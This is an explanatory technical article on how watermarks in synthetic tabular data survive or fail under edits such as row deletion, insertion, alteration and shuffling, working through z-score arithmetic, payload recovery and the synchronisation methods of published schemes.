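# How data watermarks survive noise, deletion and insertion, and why some fail

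## What a data watermark is and what it has to survive

A data watermark is a hidden statistical signal in data such as a table, text or image. Someone who holds a secret key can test for the signal and so show where the data came from. People use watermarks to prove ownership, to trace leaks and, more recently, to recognise material that AI systems have produced. Digital watermarks for pictures and sound date from the early 1990s, and *Watermarking relational data* (2003), by Agrawal, Haas and Kiernan, brought the idea to database tables.

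A company wants to sell data about its customers, but privacy rules keep it from selling the real records. Instead, it trains a generator, a machine-learning model that learns the patterns in the real table, and sells a synthetic table of artificial customers who follow much the same patterns. A year later, a similar table turns up on a stranger's website, with some rows missing and the figures slightly different. The company wants to know whether the table is its own and, if so, which buyer passed it on. *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation. Because a synthetic table is easy to copy, the owner gives each buyer a separately marked version and records which buyer received which mark.

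### Embedding and detection

Every watermark needs a carrier, the part of the data that holds the signal. In a simple example for the company's table, the carrier could be the last digit of each customer's yearly spending in cents. The company runs the customer number and its secret key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking but repeatable output, and reads the result as "odd" or "even". It then embeds the watermark by adding one cent wherever the last digit doesn't match that result.

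To detect the watermark, the company repeats the calculation on the suspicious copy and counts the rows in which the digit agrees with the key. An unrelated table of 10,000 rows would agree in about 5,000 by chance. An untouched marked copy agrees in all 10,000, and an edited one falls in between. The detector is the procedure that makes this count and uses it to decide whether the copy is marked. Other schemes carry the watermark in other features of the data, such as the sizes of groups of similar rows or the relations between columns.

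*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts table watermarks by when the mark is embedded. A post-editing scheme, like the one-cent scheme, changes data that already exist. A sampling-phase scheme steers the generator while it produces the data, for example by having it propose several rows and keeping the one that best fits the key.

Chance can produce any number of matches, so detection has to be statistical. Zhao and colleagues test the hypothesis "the table is not watermarked" against "the table is watermarked". The detector rejects the first hypothesis only when its score passes a threshold that unmarked tables hardly ever reach. The score is often a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of matches exceeds the count expected from unmarked data. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked tables that the detector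 flags as marked, and the true positive rate is the share of marked tables that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, and the company will want a very strict one because a false positive can lead to an accusation against an innocent buyer.

Setting such a threshold requires knowing how high unmarked tables score by chance. Zhao and colleagues generated 100 unmarked tables of 1,000 rows each, drew 100,000 new tables at random from that pool of rows, and set the threshold so that about 100 of the new tables scored above it, for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

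Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a single number equal to the chance that a randomly picked marked table scores higher than a randomly picked unmarked one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC because it covers all possible thresholds at once and different schemes produce scores on different scales. But the paper computes each AUC for the presence of a mark from 50 marked and 50 unmarked tables, and 50 unmarked tables are too few to show whether false alarms occur once in a thousand cases or once in a million.

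### Presence or payload

The one-cent scheme with a single key only shows that a mark is present. To learn which buyer leaked the table, the company needs a payload, which is a string of bits encoded in the watermark. Xia and colleagues assign each buyer a different string, extract a string from the suspicious table, and look for a buyer whose string differs from the extracted one in at most a set number of bits. *A Comprehensive Survey of Watermarking Relational Databases Research* (Kamran and Farooq, 2018) uses the older name "fingerprinting" for marks that differ between recipients.

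Forgiving a few wrong bits helps the payload survive edits, and it also makes false matches more likely. Suppose that an unmarked table yields a random string of L bits, that the owner has N buyers, and that the owner forgives up to d wrong bits. Xia and colleagues then put the false positive rate at

N × [C(L,0) + C(L,1) + … + C(L,d)] / 2^L,

where C(L,i) is the number of ways to pick i bits out of L. The formula requires the buyers' strings to differ enough that no string fits two of them. With 1,000 buyers and 32 bits, an exact match arises by luck about once in 4.3 million unmarked tables. If the owner forgives three wrong bits, it arises about once in 780.

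A detector can also correctly detect a mark in a table but attribute it to the wrong source. Che and colleagues therefore score detection and attribution separately, in a simulation with 100,000 registered owners who each hold a different key.

### Fragile watermarks and labels

The company needs a robust watermark, one that stays readable after people have edited the data. A fragile watermark is meant to break when anyone tampers with the data, which reveals the tampering. *A Novel Watermarking Scheme for Detecting and Recovering Distortions in Database Tables* (2010) describes a fragile watermark that places marks group by group under a secret key. The marks form a grid that shows where someone has changed the table and helps restore the true values. Such a watermark suits a hospital that wants to know whether anyone has changed its records, but it would not help the company because, as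 Kamran and Farooq note, even harmless updates usually break it.

A metadata label, such as a line in the file header that names the seller, differs from a watermark. It is stored alongside the data, anyone can read it, and it disappears when somebody copies the values into a new file.

### Why a table is a hard place to hide a signal

A photograph has millions of pixels in fixed positions, and a slight change in the brightness of one of them is invisible. A table has much less room to hide a watermark. Its rows have no fixed order, so a buyer can sort them by surname without losing any information. Anyone can also delete rows one at a time and, as Kamran and Farooq observe, still have a usable table. Xia and colleagues point out that watermarks for text and images rely on patterns across large sets of tokens (the word pieces from which a language model builds text) or pixels, whereas a table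 consists of small, independent rows. For example, Adult, a table of US census records that researchers often use for testing, has only 15 columns.

Many of those few values also can't be changed by a small amount. One can add a cent to a bill, but a column for sex or region has only a handful of possible entries, and any change to one of them is an error. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with their scheme, which changes several columns of a row together and then rounds each category to the nearest valid entry. On synthetic versions of Adult, it switched the recorded gender in roughly 30 of every 5,000 rows. They found that nearly half of those rows had already looked out of place for their recorded gender, so the damage may be milder than the count suggests.

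### The attacker

Papers on watermarking use "attack" for any edit that could weaken the mark, whatever the motive. Comparing schemes also requires a shared threat model, a statement of what the attacker has and wants, and most work on tables uses much the same one. The attacker holds the marked table and can edit it freely, but has neither the secret key nor the original table. Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker also lacks their generator and the list of buyers' marks, but knows every detail of the scheme. An attack that exploits such knowledge without the key is called adaptive.

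The attacker must also keep the table useful. Replacing every figure with random digits would remove any watermark, but it would also make the data worthless. Kamran and Farooq point out that the attacker may do more damage than intended because they don't have the original.

A successful attack must therefore preserve the data's usefulness, or utility, so whether an attack succeeds depends on how one measures utility. Che and colleagues train a predictive model on the attacked table and test it on real data. They count an attack as successful only if it weakens the watermark without lowering the model's score much. Xia and colleagues also measure how much the answers to thousands of counting and averaging queries change. These measures can give different results. If someone deletes half the rows at random, a model trained on the rest may predict almost as well as before, but every count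 will be about half its true size unless the user knows to scale it up. Owners must also preserve utility, because embedding a watermark reduces it. Che and colleagues allow each scheme they compare to lower the prediction score by at most one percentage point.

The usual attack model leaves out some attacks that are possible in practice. Xia and colleagues assume the attacker has one marked table, so their model doesn't cover two buyers who compare their copies. Che and colleagues widen the model to include an attacker who trains a new generator on the marked table and releases its output, without editing any rows.

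### The edits

Seven kinds of edit make up most tests of table watermarks. Six of them also happen in ordinary data cleaning. The seventh, perturbation, means adding noise to values. It is rare in cleaning, although statistical offices do it to protect privacy.

| Edit | Definition | Innocent version |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Adding small noise to numerical values | Noise for privacy |
| Alteration | Replacing some values with other valid values | Correcting miscoded entries |
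| Row deletion | Removing some of the rows | Dropping duplicates or incomplete records |
| Column deletion | Removing whole columns | Dropping fields that an analysis does not need |
| Row insertion | Adding rows, either new ones or copies | Appending new customers, merging two tables |
| Shuffling | Changing the order of the rows and nothing else | Sorting |
| Rounding | Replacing numbers with coarser ones | Whole dollars instead of cents |

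Attacks with the same name can differ in practice. In perturbation, the size of the noise depends on what it is scaled to. Zhao and colleagues run one test with noise of 10% of each value and another with 10% of the column's standard deviation. In a column of birth years with a standard deviation of 15 years, the first rule shifts birth years by about two centuries and the second by a year and a half. They concede that the first can destroy the meaning of such a column, but keep it partly so that their results can be compared with earlier work. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the noise to the value or the column's standard deviation, whichever is smaller.

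"Deletion" sometimes means replacing data rather than removing it. In *MUSE* (2025), the row, column and cell deletion tests fill each gap with unmarked values from the same generator, so the table keeps its size. Insertion tests also vary. Xia and colleagues duplicate existing rows, while Che and colleagues create new ones, drawing each value from within one standard deviation of the column's average. Duplicates are an easier test for a mark embedded in individual rows, because each copy also carries the mark.

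Zhao and colleagues test drastic rounding. They keep only the first significant digit of each number, so that 4,837 becomes 4,000, and in a separate test they reduce each numerical column to ten levels. Even milder rounding, to whole dollars, would completely erase the one-cent scheme's watermark and leave the table almost as useful.

Shuffling rows changes no values and takes the attacker no effort, so it seems the least serious of the seven. Zhao and colleagues still insist on testing it because it rules out an otherwise attractive design. If rows stayed in place, a scheme could combine the key with the row number to decide what each row should look like, and the detector could repeat the calculation exactly. After one sort, the row numbers point to the wrong rows. They leave out shuffled columns because the headers and typical values usually make the old order easy to restore.

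## How much signal each kind of edit removes

If the detector can match every surviving value to the right part of the key even after the rows are sorted, the damage from an edit depends only on how many carriers remain and how often they agree with the key. We can calculate that damage with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of deletion, insertion and alteration

Take n carriers, each of which agrees with the key half the time in unmarked data. Chance alone then produces about n/2 matches, with a standard deviation of √n/2. In a marked table, each carrier agrees with probability 1/2 + e, where e is the excess over chance, so the detector finds a surplus of about ne matches. Dividing the surplus by the standard deviation gives the expected z-score:

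z = ne / (√n/2) = 2e√n.

*Watermarking Generative Tabular Data* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024) scores each column of a table this way. Zhao and colleagues write the expected score in the same form for tables with m carriers in each of N rows, so n = mN.

Suppose a table has 5,000 carriers and 60% of them match, so e = 0.1. Chance alone would produce 2,500 matches on average, and the detector finds about 3,000. The surplus is 500, the standard deviation is 35.4, and z is 14.1.

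Deleting a random fraction d of the rows removes the same fraction of the surplus. It also leaves fewer carriers to produce chance variation, which multiplies the standard deviation by √(1−d). Together, these changes multiply z by √(1−d).

Inserting unmarked rows doesn't change the surplus on average, because those rows match the key half the time, but it does add chance variation. With r unmarked rows for every original row, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1+r), and z shrinks by the same factor.

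Alteration is the most damaging of the three kinds of edit. Replacing a random fraction a of the values with unmarked ones removes that fraction of the surplus, but the new values are still counted and still add chance variation. The standard deviation therefore stays the same, and z falls to 1−a times its original value.

| Edit to the example table | Surplus matches | Standard deviation | z-score |
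|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 35.4 | 14.1 |
| Delete half the rows | 250 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Double the table with unmarked rows | 500 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Replace half the values | 250 | 35.4 | 7.1 |

The factors multiply when someone combines edits. Suppose someone deletes 20% of the rows, adds one unmarked row for every four that remain, then replaces 10% of the values. The combined factor is 0.894 × 0.894 × 0.9 = 0.72, so z drops from 14.1 to 10.2. The first two steps return the table to its original size with a fifth of its rows replaced, and their combined factor of 0.8 matches the alteration rule. *MUSE* also refills the table in its deletion test, so removing 10% of the rows lowers the z-score by 10%, compared with 5% in a test that only drops them.

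All three rules assume that edits are made without regard to the mark. Someone who knew the key could remove more signal with each change by turning matches into mismatches. He et al. calculate how many such changes would bring a fully marked table below the usual 5% significance threshold. For a single column of 5,000 values, their formula gives about 2,430 changes. Without the key, about half of all random replacements produce another match, so the same result takes twice as many changes, or 97% of the column.

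### Checking the rules against measured scores

Zhao and colleagues ran a comparison large enough to test this arithmetic. They trained a generator on five public datasets: census records (Adult), simulated telescope readings (Magic), online shop visits (Shoppers), credit-card clients (Default) and dried-bean measurements (Drybean). They then marked synthetic tables with five schemes. The scheme by He and colleagues moves each number into a nearby interval that the key allows. TabularMark (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changes a tenth of the cells in one column. MUSE and TabWak embed the mark while the generator produces the data. TAB-DRW, which Zhao and colleagues propose, spreads the mark across the columns of each row.

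Zhao and colleagues tested marked tables of 5,000 rows against ten attacks. Three delete rows, columns or cells, three add noise, two make numbers coarser, one resamples the rows to even out the classes, and one shuffles them. Each score is an average over 100 runs, except for TabWak, which got ten because its detector takes 22 to 35 seconds on a table of 1,000 rows. For four of the schemes, they converted the detector's output into a common z-score, using the mean and standard deviation measured on unmarked tables, but they kept TabularMark's own detector.

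Starting scores vary widely. The He scheme scores 16.54 on Adult and 172.2 on Magic, with the same number of rows. It was designed for continuous numbers, and Magic has ten columns of them while Adult has none. But the rules concern ratios, so a scheme's starting score shouldn't matter.

Zhao and colleagues also scored unedited tables of 1,000 rows. If z grows with the square root of the number of carriers, the larger tables should score √5 ≈ 2.24 times as high. Across five schemes and five datasets, 23 of the 25 ratios are between 2.19 and 2.33. The exceptions are TabWak on Shoppers and TabularMark on Default, both at about 2.5.

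According to the paper's appendix, the row-deletion attack removes 10% of the rows, so each score should fall to √0.9 = 0.949 of its starting value. On Adult, the He scheme's score falls from 16.54 to 15.69, a ratio of 0.949. The other ratios, calculated from the published averages, are as follows.

| Scheme | Adult | Magic | Shoppers | Default | Drybean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
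| MUSE | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.948 |
| TAB-DRW | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| TabWak | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.920 | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| TabularMark | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 0.798 |

The first three schemes follow the rule almost perfectly, although they hide their marks in quite different ways. They also follow it when Zhao and colleagues delete 20% of the rows, where the rule gives 0.894 and the measured ratios run from 0.889 to 0.899. (This leaves out three of the He scheme's five scores at 20%, which repeat the scores at 10% to the second decimal and look like a copying error.)

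TabWak's ratios scatter more, probably because each score is an average of only ten runs. A z-score varies by about 1 from run to run, so the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 0.3, or 3% of TabWak's starting score on Shoppers.

TabularMark is an exception. After deletion, its score on Shoppers falls from 22.94 to 15.48, where the rule gives 21.8, and over 100 runs that gap is too large to be chance. The likely cause is that TabularMark's detector has to pair each suspicious row with its counterpart in a stored original table, and it apparently gets some of the pairs wrong. Shuffling the rows leaves the other four schemes' scores almost unchanged, but it lowers TabularMark's from 17.28 to 10.46 on Drybean and from 22.02 to 15.26 on Magic. TabularMark's scores also vary by about 3 between runs, three times as much as counting noise alone would produce. The drop on Shoppers is therefore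 weak evidence about the effect of deletion itself.

The "cell deletion" attack tests the alteration rule, because it actually replaces 10% of the cells with unmarked values. The rule gives a ratio of 0.9. On Adult, the He scheme falls from 16.54 to 14.88, a ratio of 0.900, and the ratios for Magic and Drybean are both 0.899. Shoppers (0.925) and Default (0.882) fit less well, and Zhao and colleagues don't discuss why.

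In the other schemes, a carrier spans several cells. If the detector needs k cells to read one carrier, and replacing any one of them randomises the result, then replacing a fraction a of the cells leaves (1−a)^k of the surplus. With three cells per carrier, replacing 10% of the cells lowers the z-score by 27%. This is one reason the schemes differ much more under cell replacement than under row deletion.

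None of the ten attacks adds unmarked rows. Che and colleagues tested insertion of such rows on eight schemes, but they report AUC, so their ratios can't be checked in the same way. Their explanation of the results agrees with the arithmetic for schemes such as MUSE and TabWak, whose detectors pool evidence from all rows. In these schemes, new rows dilute the signal without removing it, and AUC stays comparatively high. TabularMark and an older scheme, S2R2W, do worse. Both find their marked rows through a tag computed from the row's values, and an inserted row can happen to have the same tag as a marked one.

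The paper attributes S2R2W's quick degradation under deletion to the scheme marking only some of the rows, since deleting those rows removes the evidence. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because random deletion removes the same share of marked rows however few there are. A table with 200 marked rows that always match starts at z = 14.1, as does one with 5,000 marked rows that match 60% of the time, and both drop to 10.0 when half the rows are deleted. Marking few rows may give S2R2W a lower starting score, which would bring it to the detection threshold sooner, or it may degrade quickly because it encodes its mark as a string of bits.

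### Why a payload fails sooner

Suppose the owner of the example table uses its 5,000 carriers to encode a 32-bit payload. Each bit then has about 156 carriers and a z-score of 2.5. The detector reads each bit by majority vote and misreads it when chance outweighs the surplus. At z = 2.5 this happens about 0.6% of the time, which is harmless as long as the owner tolerates a few wrong bits.

Xia and colleagues give the chance of missing the right buyer. If each of L bits is wrong with probability β, independently of the others, and the owner forgives up to d errors, that chance is

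1 − [C(L,0)(1−β)^L + C(L,1)β(1−β)^(L−1) + … + C(L,d)β^d(1−β)^(L−d)].

The edits that barely affect the test for presence now have very different effects. The last column below assumes the owner tolerates three errors.

| Edit | z, all carriers | z, one bit | Chance that a bit is wrong | Chance of missing the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 2.5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| Delete half the rows | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.9% | 3% |
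| Replace half the values | 7.1 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 44% |

After someone replaces half the values, a z-score of 7.1 is still very strong evidence that the table carries the mark, but the owner would fail to identify the buyer nearly half the time. Tolerating more wrong bits would help little because it would produce many more false matches. With 1,000 buyers, raising the limit from three wrong bits to five would increase the rate of false matches from one in 780 unmarked tables to about one in 18.

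When both tests have a false positive rate of about 0.1%, the test for presence misses 1% of marked tables once 85% of the rows are deleted or 62% of the values are replaced. The payload test reaches that miss rate at 40% deletion or 23% replacement.

A longer payload is harder to recover because each bit gets fewer carriers and more bits have to be correct. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the chance of recovering an n-bit block without error as (1−p)^n, where p is the error rate per bit. In the example table with half its values replaced, a 16-bit payload would be recovered without error 53% of the time and a 32-bit one only 3% of the time. In the paper's tests on AI-generated text, the match rates of two existing methods fell by 65 and 62 percentage points between 16 and 32 bits, and neither exceeded 30% at 32 bits.

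*DHMark* (2026), which proposes another watermark for AI-generated text, also finds that longer payloads are more fragile. Its detector accepted 98.9% of marked texts on average with 32 bits and 94.8% with 64. With 128 bits, it accepted 67% after random deletion and 60% after random substitution. The detector missed more marked texts because it had too little reliable evidence, while its false positive rate stayed at zero throughout. Longer payloads are also more fragile in images. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), the average share of wrong bits after compression rises from 35% with the smallest payload to 49% with the largest, which is barely better than guessing.

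Owners can plan for these edits using a method from Xia and colleagues. The owner chooses acceptable rates of false positives and misses, calculates the highest error rate each bit can have, and then makes the mark strong enough to stay below that rate under a stated amount of noise, alteration and deletion. In the example, a 1% miss rate allows each bit to be wrong 2.7% of the time, which requires about 93 intact carriers per bit.

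The majority vote also causes part of the weakness, because a bit that wins by one carrier counts as much as a bit that wins by fifty. An owner with a list of buyers could skip the vote and compare all 5,000 carriers with the full pattern expected for each buyer. With half the values replaced, the right buyer's pattern would still score about 7.1, while a pattern that differs in half its bits would score around zero. Testing 1,000 buyers raises the threshold needed to keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1% from about 3.1 to about 4.8, which is still well below 7.1. Buyers whose strings differ in only a few bits would be harder to tell apart.

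### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

Random deletion and insertion therefore weaken a mark slowly. Published graphs can still show a sudden drop, because many papers plot the share of marked tables that the detector catches, and that share barely changes until the z-score gets close to the threshold. In the example, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch 99.9% of marked tables after 80% of the rows are deleted but only about half after 95% are deleted, while the z-score falls gradually from 6.3 to 3.2. AUC also obscures the decline, because it stays near 1.0 as long as marked and unmarked scores hardly overlap.

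Some z-scores collapse under a mild edit, which a threshold can't explain. The He scheme loses 5% of its score on Adult when a tenth of the rows are deleted, but its score drops from 16.54 to 0.00 when Zhao and colleagues add noise to the numbers. Under the alteration rule, a score of zero would mean that the noise had in effect replaced every carrier. TabularMark's losses under shuffling need a different explanation, since every carrier is still there with its original value. The detector fails to match each row to its part of the key, a step this arithmetic assumes works.

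## How the detector finds the marked rows again

Synchronisation is the detector's ability to match each surviving piece of data to the right part of the key. In the one-cent scheme, it depends on the customer number, which the detector hashes with the secret key. If a buyer renumbers the 10,000 customers and changes nothing else, the detector compares each digit with the one expected for a different customer. About 5,000 digits match, as in an unmarked table, and the z-score drops from 100 to around zero.

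When the detector checks a carrier against the wrong part of the key, the carrier matches half the time, as a replaced value does. The alteration rule therefore also covers lost synchronisation. If the detector checks a fraction s of the carriers against the wrong part of the key, z falls to 1−s times its original value. In some schemes the detector loses one carrier when a row is deleted, but in others it can lose nearly all of them.

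### Hashing the primary key

Early schemes find rows through the primary key, a column such as the customer number that has a different value in every row. The primary key isn't secret, unlike the key that controls the watermark. Agrawal and Kiernan's 2002 scheme, which they developed further in the 2003 paper with Haas, hashes each row's primary key together with the secret key. A row carries a mark if the result is divisible by, say, 10. The remainder after dividing the result by the number of usable columns determines which column to mark, and another remainder determines which of the value's least significant bits to set.

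The detector repeats the calculation for every row of the suspicious table. A row's place depends only on its own primary key, so sorting the table or deleting other rows doesn't change it. Deletion and insertion weaken the mark gradually, following the square-root rules. But the scheme has no payload, so it can't identify the buyer who leaked the table.

### Groups between marker rows

In *Rights Protection for Relational Data*, Sion, Atallah and Prabhakar (2003) store each bit of the payload in a group of rows. They sort the rows by a keyed hash of the primary key, so nobody can reproduce the order without the secret key, and cut the sorted list into groups. Within each group, they count the values that exceed the group's average by more than a set multiple of its standard deviation. In one example, the group represents 1 if more than 10% of its values are that high and 0 if fewer than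 7% are. The owner slightly changes some values until the group represents the intended bit.

This way of storing a bit tolerates some large edits because the average and the standard deviation change with the data. In one of the paper's tests, raising all the values by 20% altered only 6% of the mark data, while raising about half of them by the same amount did the most damage.

The detector still has to find where each group begins. *Watermarking Relational Databases using Optimization Based Techniques* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2006) describes a 2004 version of the scheme that uses a row as a marker if its hash is divisible by a number m. Each group runs from one marker to the next. The detector numbers the groups by counting markers, so a single missing marker makes the count wrong.

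Shehab and colleagues compute a similar hash but use every remainder, so that each row gets its own group number:

group = H(K ‖ H(p ‖ K)) mod m.

Here p is the row's primary key, K is the secret key, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. "Mod m" means the remainder after division by m.

A table of twelve rows is enough to compare the two methods. Suppose the hashes are 4, 7, 9, 16, 18, 23, 28, 29, 35, 40, 42 and 45, m is 4, and the owner embeds the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. For simplicity, every row holds its group's bit, and the detector takes a majority vote within each group. Then someone deletes the row with hash 16.

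| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, before | 4, 7, 9 → **1** | 16, 18, 23 → **0** | 28, 29, 35 → **1** | 40, 42, 45 → **0** |
| Markers, after | 4, 7, 9, 18, 23 → **1** | 28, 29, 35 → **1** | 40, 42, 45 → **0** | missing |
| Remainders, before | 4, 16, 28, 40 → **1** | 9, 29, 45 → **0** | 18, 42 → **1** | 7, 23, 35 → **0** |
| Remainders, after | 4, 28, 40 → **1** | 9, 29, 45 → **0** | 18, 42 → **1** | 7, 23, 35 → **0** |

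With markers, the first two groups merge, and the detector reads the merged group as a 1 because three of its rows hold a 1 and two hold a 0. Every later bit moves up one place, so the detector reads only one of the four bits correctly, even though eleven of the twelve rows are intact. With remainders, one group loses one row and nothing else changes.

An alternating mark is the worst case for such a shift, since a random mark would still match about half its bits by chance. Insertion causes the opposite shift. A new row with hash 32 would be a marker, so it would split the third group in two and move the last bit one place later. In the remainder scheme, the same row would just join the first group.

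Random deletion is very likely to remove at least one marker. If a table has ten markers and someone deletes 10% of the rows, all ten survive with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. With 100 markers, the probability is about 0.003%. At that rate of deletion, the count in a long table is off by one more place roughly every ten groups. Repeating the mark many times and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the votes for one bit come from groups that hold different bits.

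Shehab and colleagues say that Agrawal and Kiernan's scheme can fail in the same way. This seems mistaken, because that scheme gives every marked row its own address and has no sequence of bits that could shift.

### Storing the markers

In their 2003 paper, Sion and colleagues deal with lost markers by having the owner store the first row of every group. The detector reads down the sorted list, and each stored row it reaches identifies the group that starts there. If someone deletes the first row of group 8, the detector reads past the end of group 7 until it reaches the first row of group 9. It keeps at most one group's worth of rows for group 7 and discards the rest. Group 8 is lost, but group 9 and all later groups are still in their proper places.

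Shehab and colleagues object that this detector is no longer blind, meaning it needs more than the suspicious table and the owner's secret settings. But the owner has to store little extra data. Sion and colleagues tested their scheme on up to 141,075 rows from Wal-Mart's sales database. With groups of about 70 rows, the owner would have to store about 2,000 rows, or 1.4% of the table.

The deletion results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the watermark survives the loss of half the data or more. Sion and colleagues embedded a 12-bit mark in 8,000 rows, using groups of 30, which leaves room for about 22 copies of each bit. After 45–50% of the data was deleted, 40–45% of the watermark, or about five bits, survived. Even if the detector could identify those five bits, an unmarked table would match them by chance once in 32 times, which is much too often to support a claim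 of ownership. In a separate test, single groups of 35 values could lose about a quarter of their values before the bit flipped.

### Testing groups based on remainders

Shehab and colleagues read each bit from a similar statistic, the "tail count". This is the share of a group's values at or above the group's average plus c standard deviations, where c is a secret number between 0 and 1. They search for the permitted changes that make the tail count as large as possible to embed a 1, or as small as possible to embed a 0. Groups carrying a 1 therefore have much larger tail counts than groups carrying a 0, so an edit has to change a group's tail count a lot to flip its bit.

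The detector reads a 1 if the tail count exceeds a threshold T. Earlier work had set such limits by hand. Shehab and colleagues choose T to minimise the chance of a misread bit, using the tail counts they recorded during embedding. The best T satisfies

P₁ f(T | 1) = P₀ f(T | 0),

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of groups that hold a 1 and a 0, and f is the distribution of tail counts in each kind of group. In one experiment, the best threshold was 0.2349.

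Their main experiments used 150,000 records of customers' daily power consumption. They embedded a 16-bit mark in 2,048 groups and allowed no value to change by more than 10%. An average group therefore had 73 rows, and each bit had 128 copies. The detector skipped any group with fewer than ten rows and recorded its bit as missing, which kept the later bits in place. It then took a majority vote among the remaining copies of each bit.

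| Edit | Groups based on remainders | Groups between markers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random rows | All bits correct after more than 85% deletion | About 50% correct after 10% deletion |
| Inserting rows with copied values | All bits correct after the table doubles in size | About 50% correct after 10% insertion |
| Inserting rows with random values | All bits correct after the table grows by 85% | Not reported |
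| Raising half the values by 10% and lowering the rest by 10% | All bits correct | Not reported |

A 50% match is no better than guessing, so the marker scheme failed completely after an edit that lowers a z-score by only 5% when synchronisation holds. The comparison was probably run without the stored list of markers, because the list would have limited the damage to about a tenth of the groups. The comparison shows the danger of counting markers, but it isn't a fair test of the 2003 scheme used with that list.

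The remainder scheme does well at 85% deletion, but that is close to its limit. Only 22,500 rows remain, an average of 11 per group. By chance, about a third of the groups have fewer than the ten rows needed to read them, but the rest still provide more than 80 copies of each bit. After 95% deletion, only about nine of the 2,048 groups would be large enough to read, too few for even one copy of a 16-bit mark.

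In the alteration tests, Shehab and colleagues multiplied half of the chosen values by 1+β and the other half by 1−β. The share of correct bits fell to 85% as β grew, but by then half the rows had moved outside the 10% limit the owner considered acceptable. When they drew each change at random between zero and β, the mark stayed fully readable up to a β of about 20%. These tests changed the values that hold the mark but left the primary keys alone, so they could not disrupt synchronisation.

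### Individual addresses for a payload

In *Rights Protection for Categorical Data* (2005), Sion, Atallah and Prabhakar address each row individually to mark columns of categories, such as product codes or cities. They hash the row's primary key with one secret key to decide whether the row carries a bit, and with another to decide which bit. They then give the row a category whose position in the list of possible categories is odd or even, depending on the bit. Each choice depends only on the row itself, so the method "naturally survives" deletion and addition, as they put it.

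One test of the scheme embedded a 10-bit mark in Wal-Mart's item numbers. After 80% of the data was removed, the detector got about a quarter of the mark wrong. However, the implementation kept a table of which row held which bit, so the test shows how well the mark survives deletion when the owner stores those locations. It doesn't show whether a detector could recompute them.

The detector has to recompute the addresses, and in the published formula the length of an address depends on the number of rows in the table. If a detector used the row count of a copy with half its rows missing, each address would be one binary digit too short, and the detector would assign nearly every bit to the wrong position. The owner can avoid this by recording the original row count. Shehab and colleagues avoid it by fixing m when they embed the mark.

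### When the primary key is missing or renumbered

All of these methods fail if the primary key changes. If the rows in the power-consumption experiment were renumbered, each would have only about a 1 in 2,048 chance of landing in its original group. Each group would become a random mixture of rows that used to hold ones and zeros, so the detector could learn nothing about the mark from the group's tail count.

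In 2003, Sion and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an attacker would replace the primary key. That assumption is reasonable for a working database, where other tables refer to the customer number, but much less so for the company's synthetic table. Its customers don't exist, so their numbers carry no information, and a buyer who wants to train a model would probably drop the column anyway.

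The usual fallback is a virtual primary key, an identifier that the detector computes from the row's other values. For a single-column table, Shehab and colleagues suggest using the most significant bits of each value, assuming that embedding the mark will rarely change them. For larger tables, they suggest columns that identify a person, such as a patient's name, address and date of birth, but a hospital would remove these columns before sharing its records.

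A virtual key has to be both stable and distinctive, and these aims conflict. Suppose yearly spending ranges from $0 to $10,240, and the company uses the top ten bits as a virtual key, which divides the range into 1,024 steps of $10. If someone shifts every value by a random amount of up to $5 up or down, about a quarter of the values cross into another step. Their hashes then change completely, and the detector looks for the wrong bit or ignores the row. With a five-bit key, each step is $320 wide, and the same noise affects fewer than 1% of the rows. But 10,000 customers then have only 32 possible keys, so on average more than 300 customers share each key.

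Duplicate virtual keys waste much of the table's capacity, because rows with the same key always go into the same group. With a ten-bit key, at most 1,024 of the 2,048 groups in the power-consumption experiment could contain any rows. Shehab and colleagues also warn that duplicates can reveal how the scheme groups the rows, and recommend choosing the number of bits that produces the fewest duplicates.

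Combining columns makes a key more distinctive but also easier to break. If a key combines two columns and noise independently changes each column's code in a quarter of the rows, only 56% of the rows keep both codes.

For categorical data, Sion and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They embed the mark several times, using a different column as the key each time, so that at least one pair of columns may survive if someone removes the others. This doesn't work well when the substitute key has few possible values. If it has only two, the rule that selects rows can only pick no rows, all rows, or every row with one of the two values. Repeated values can also expose which rows carry the mark, so Sion and colleagues avoid reusing values and spread the mark over several secret keys.

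### S2R2W with a virtual key

S2R2W, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, needs a primary key. When Che and colleagues compared eight schemes, they gave S2R2W a virtual key made from the top ten bits of one column. One of their two datasets, a table of house prices, has 14,581 training rows. Ten bits allow at most 1,024 different keys, so a synthetic table of that size would have at least 14 rows per key on average.

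Che and colleagues blame collisions between new and marked rows for S2R2W's poor results under row insertion. Their test makes collisions especially likely because it draws the new values from around the column's average, where many tables have most of their rows. The harm from a collision depends on the detector. If it pools all the rows with a given key, a new unmarked row only dilutes the signal, just as it would under a real primary key. If it is designed for one row per key, it may read the new row instead of the marked one.

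S2R2W also lost accuracy quickly when Che and colleagues added noise. They attribute this to damage to the marked values, but noise also changes the virtual keys of some rows, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

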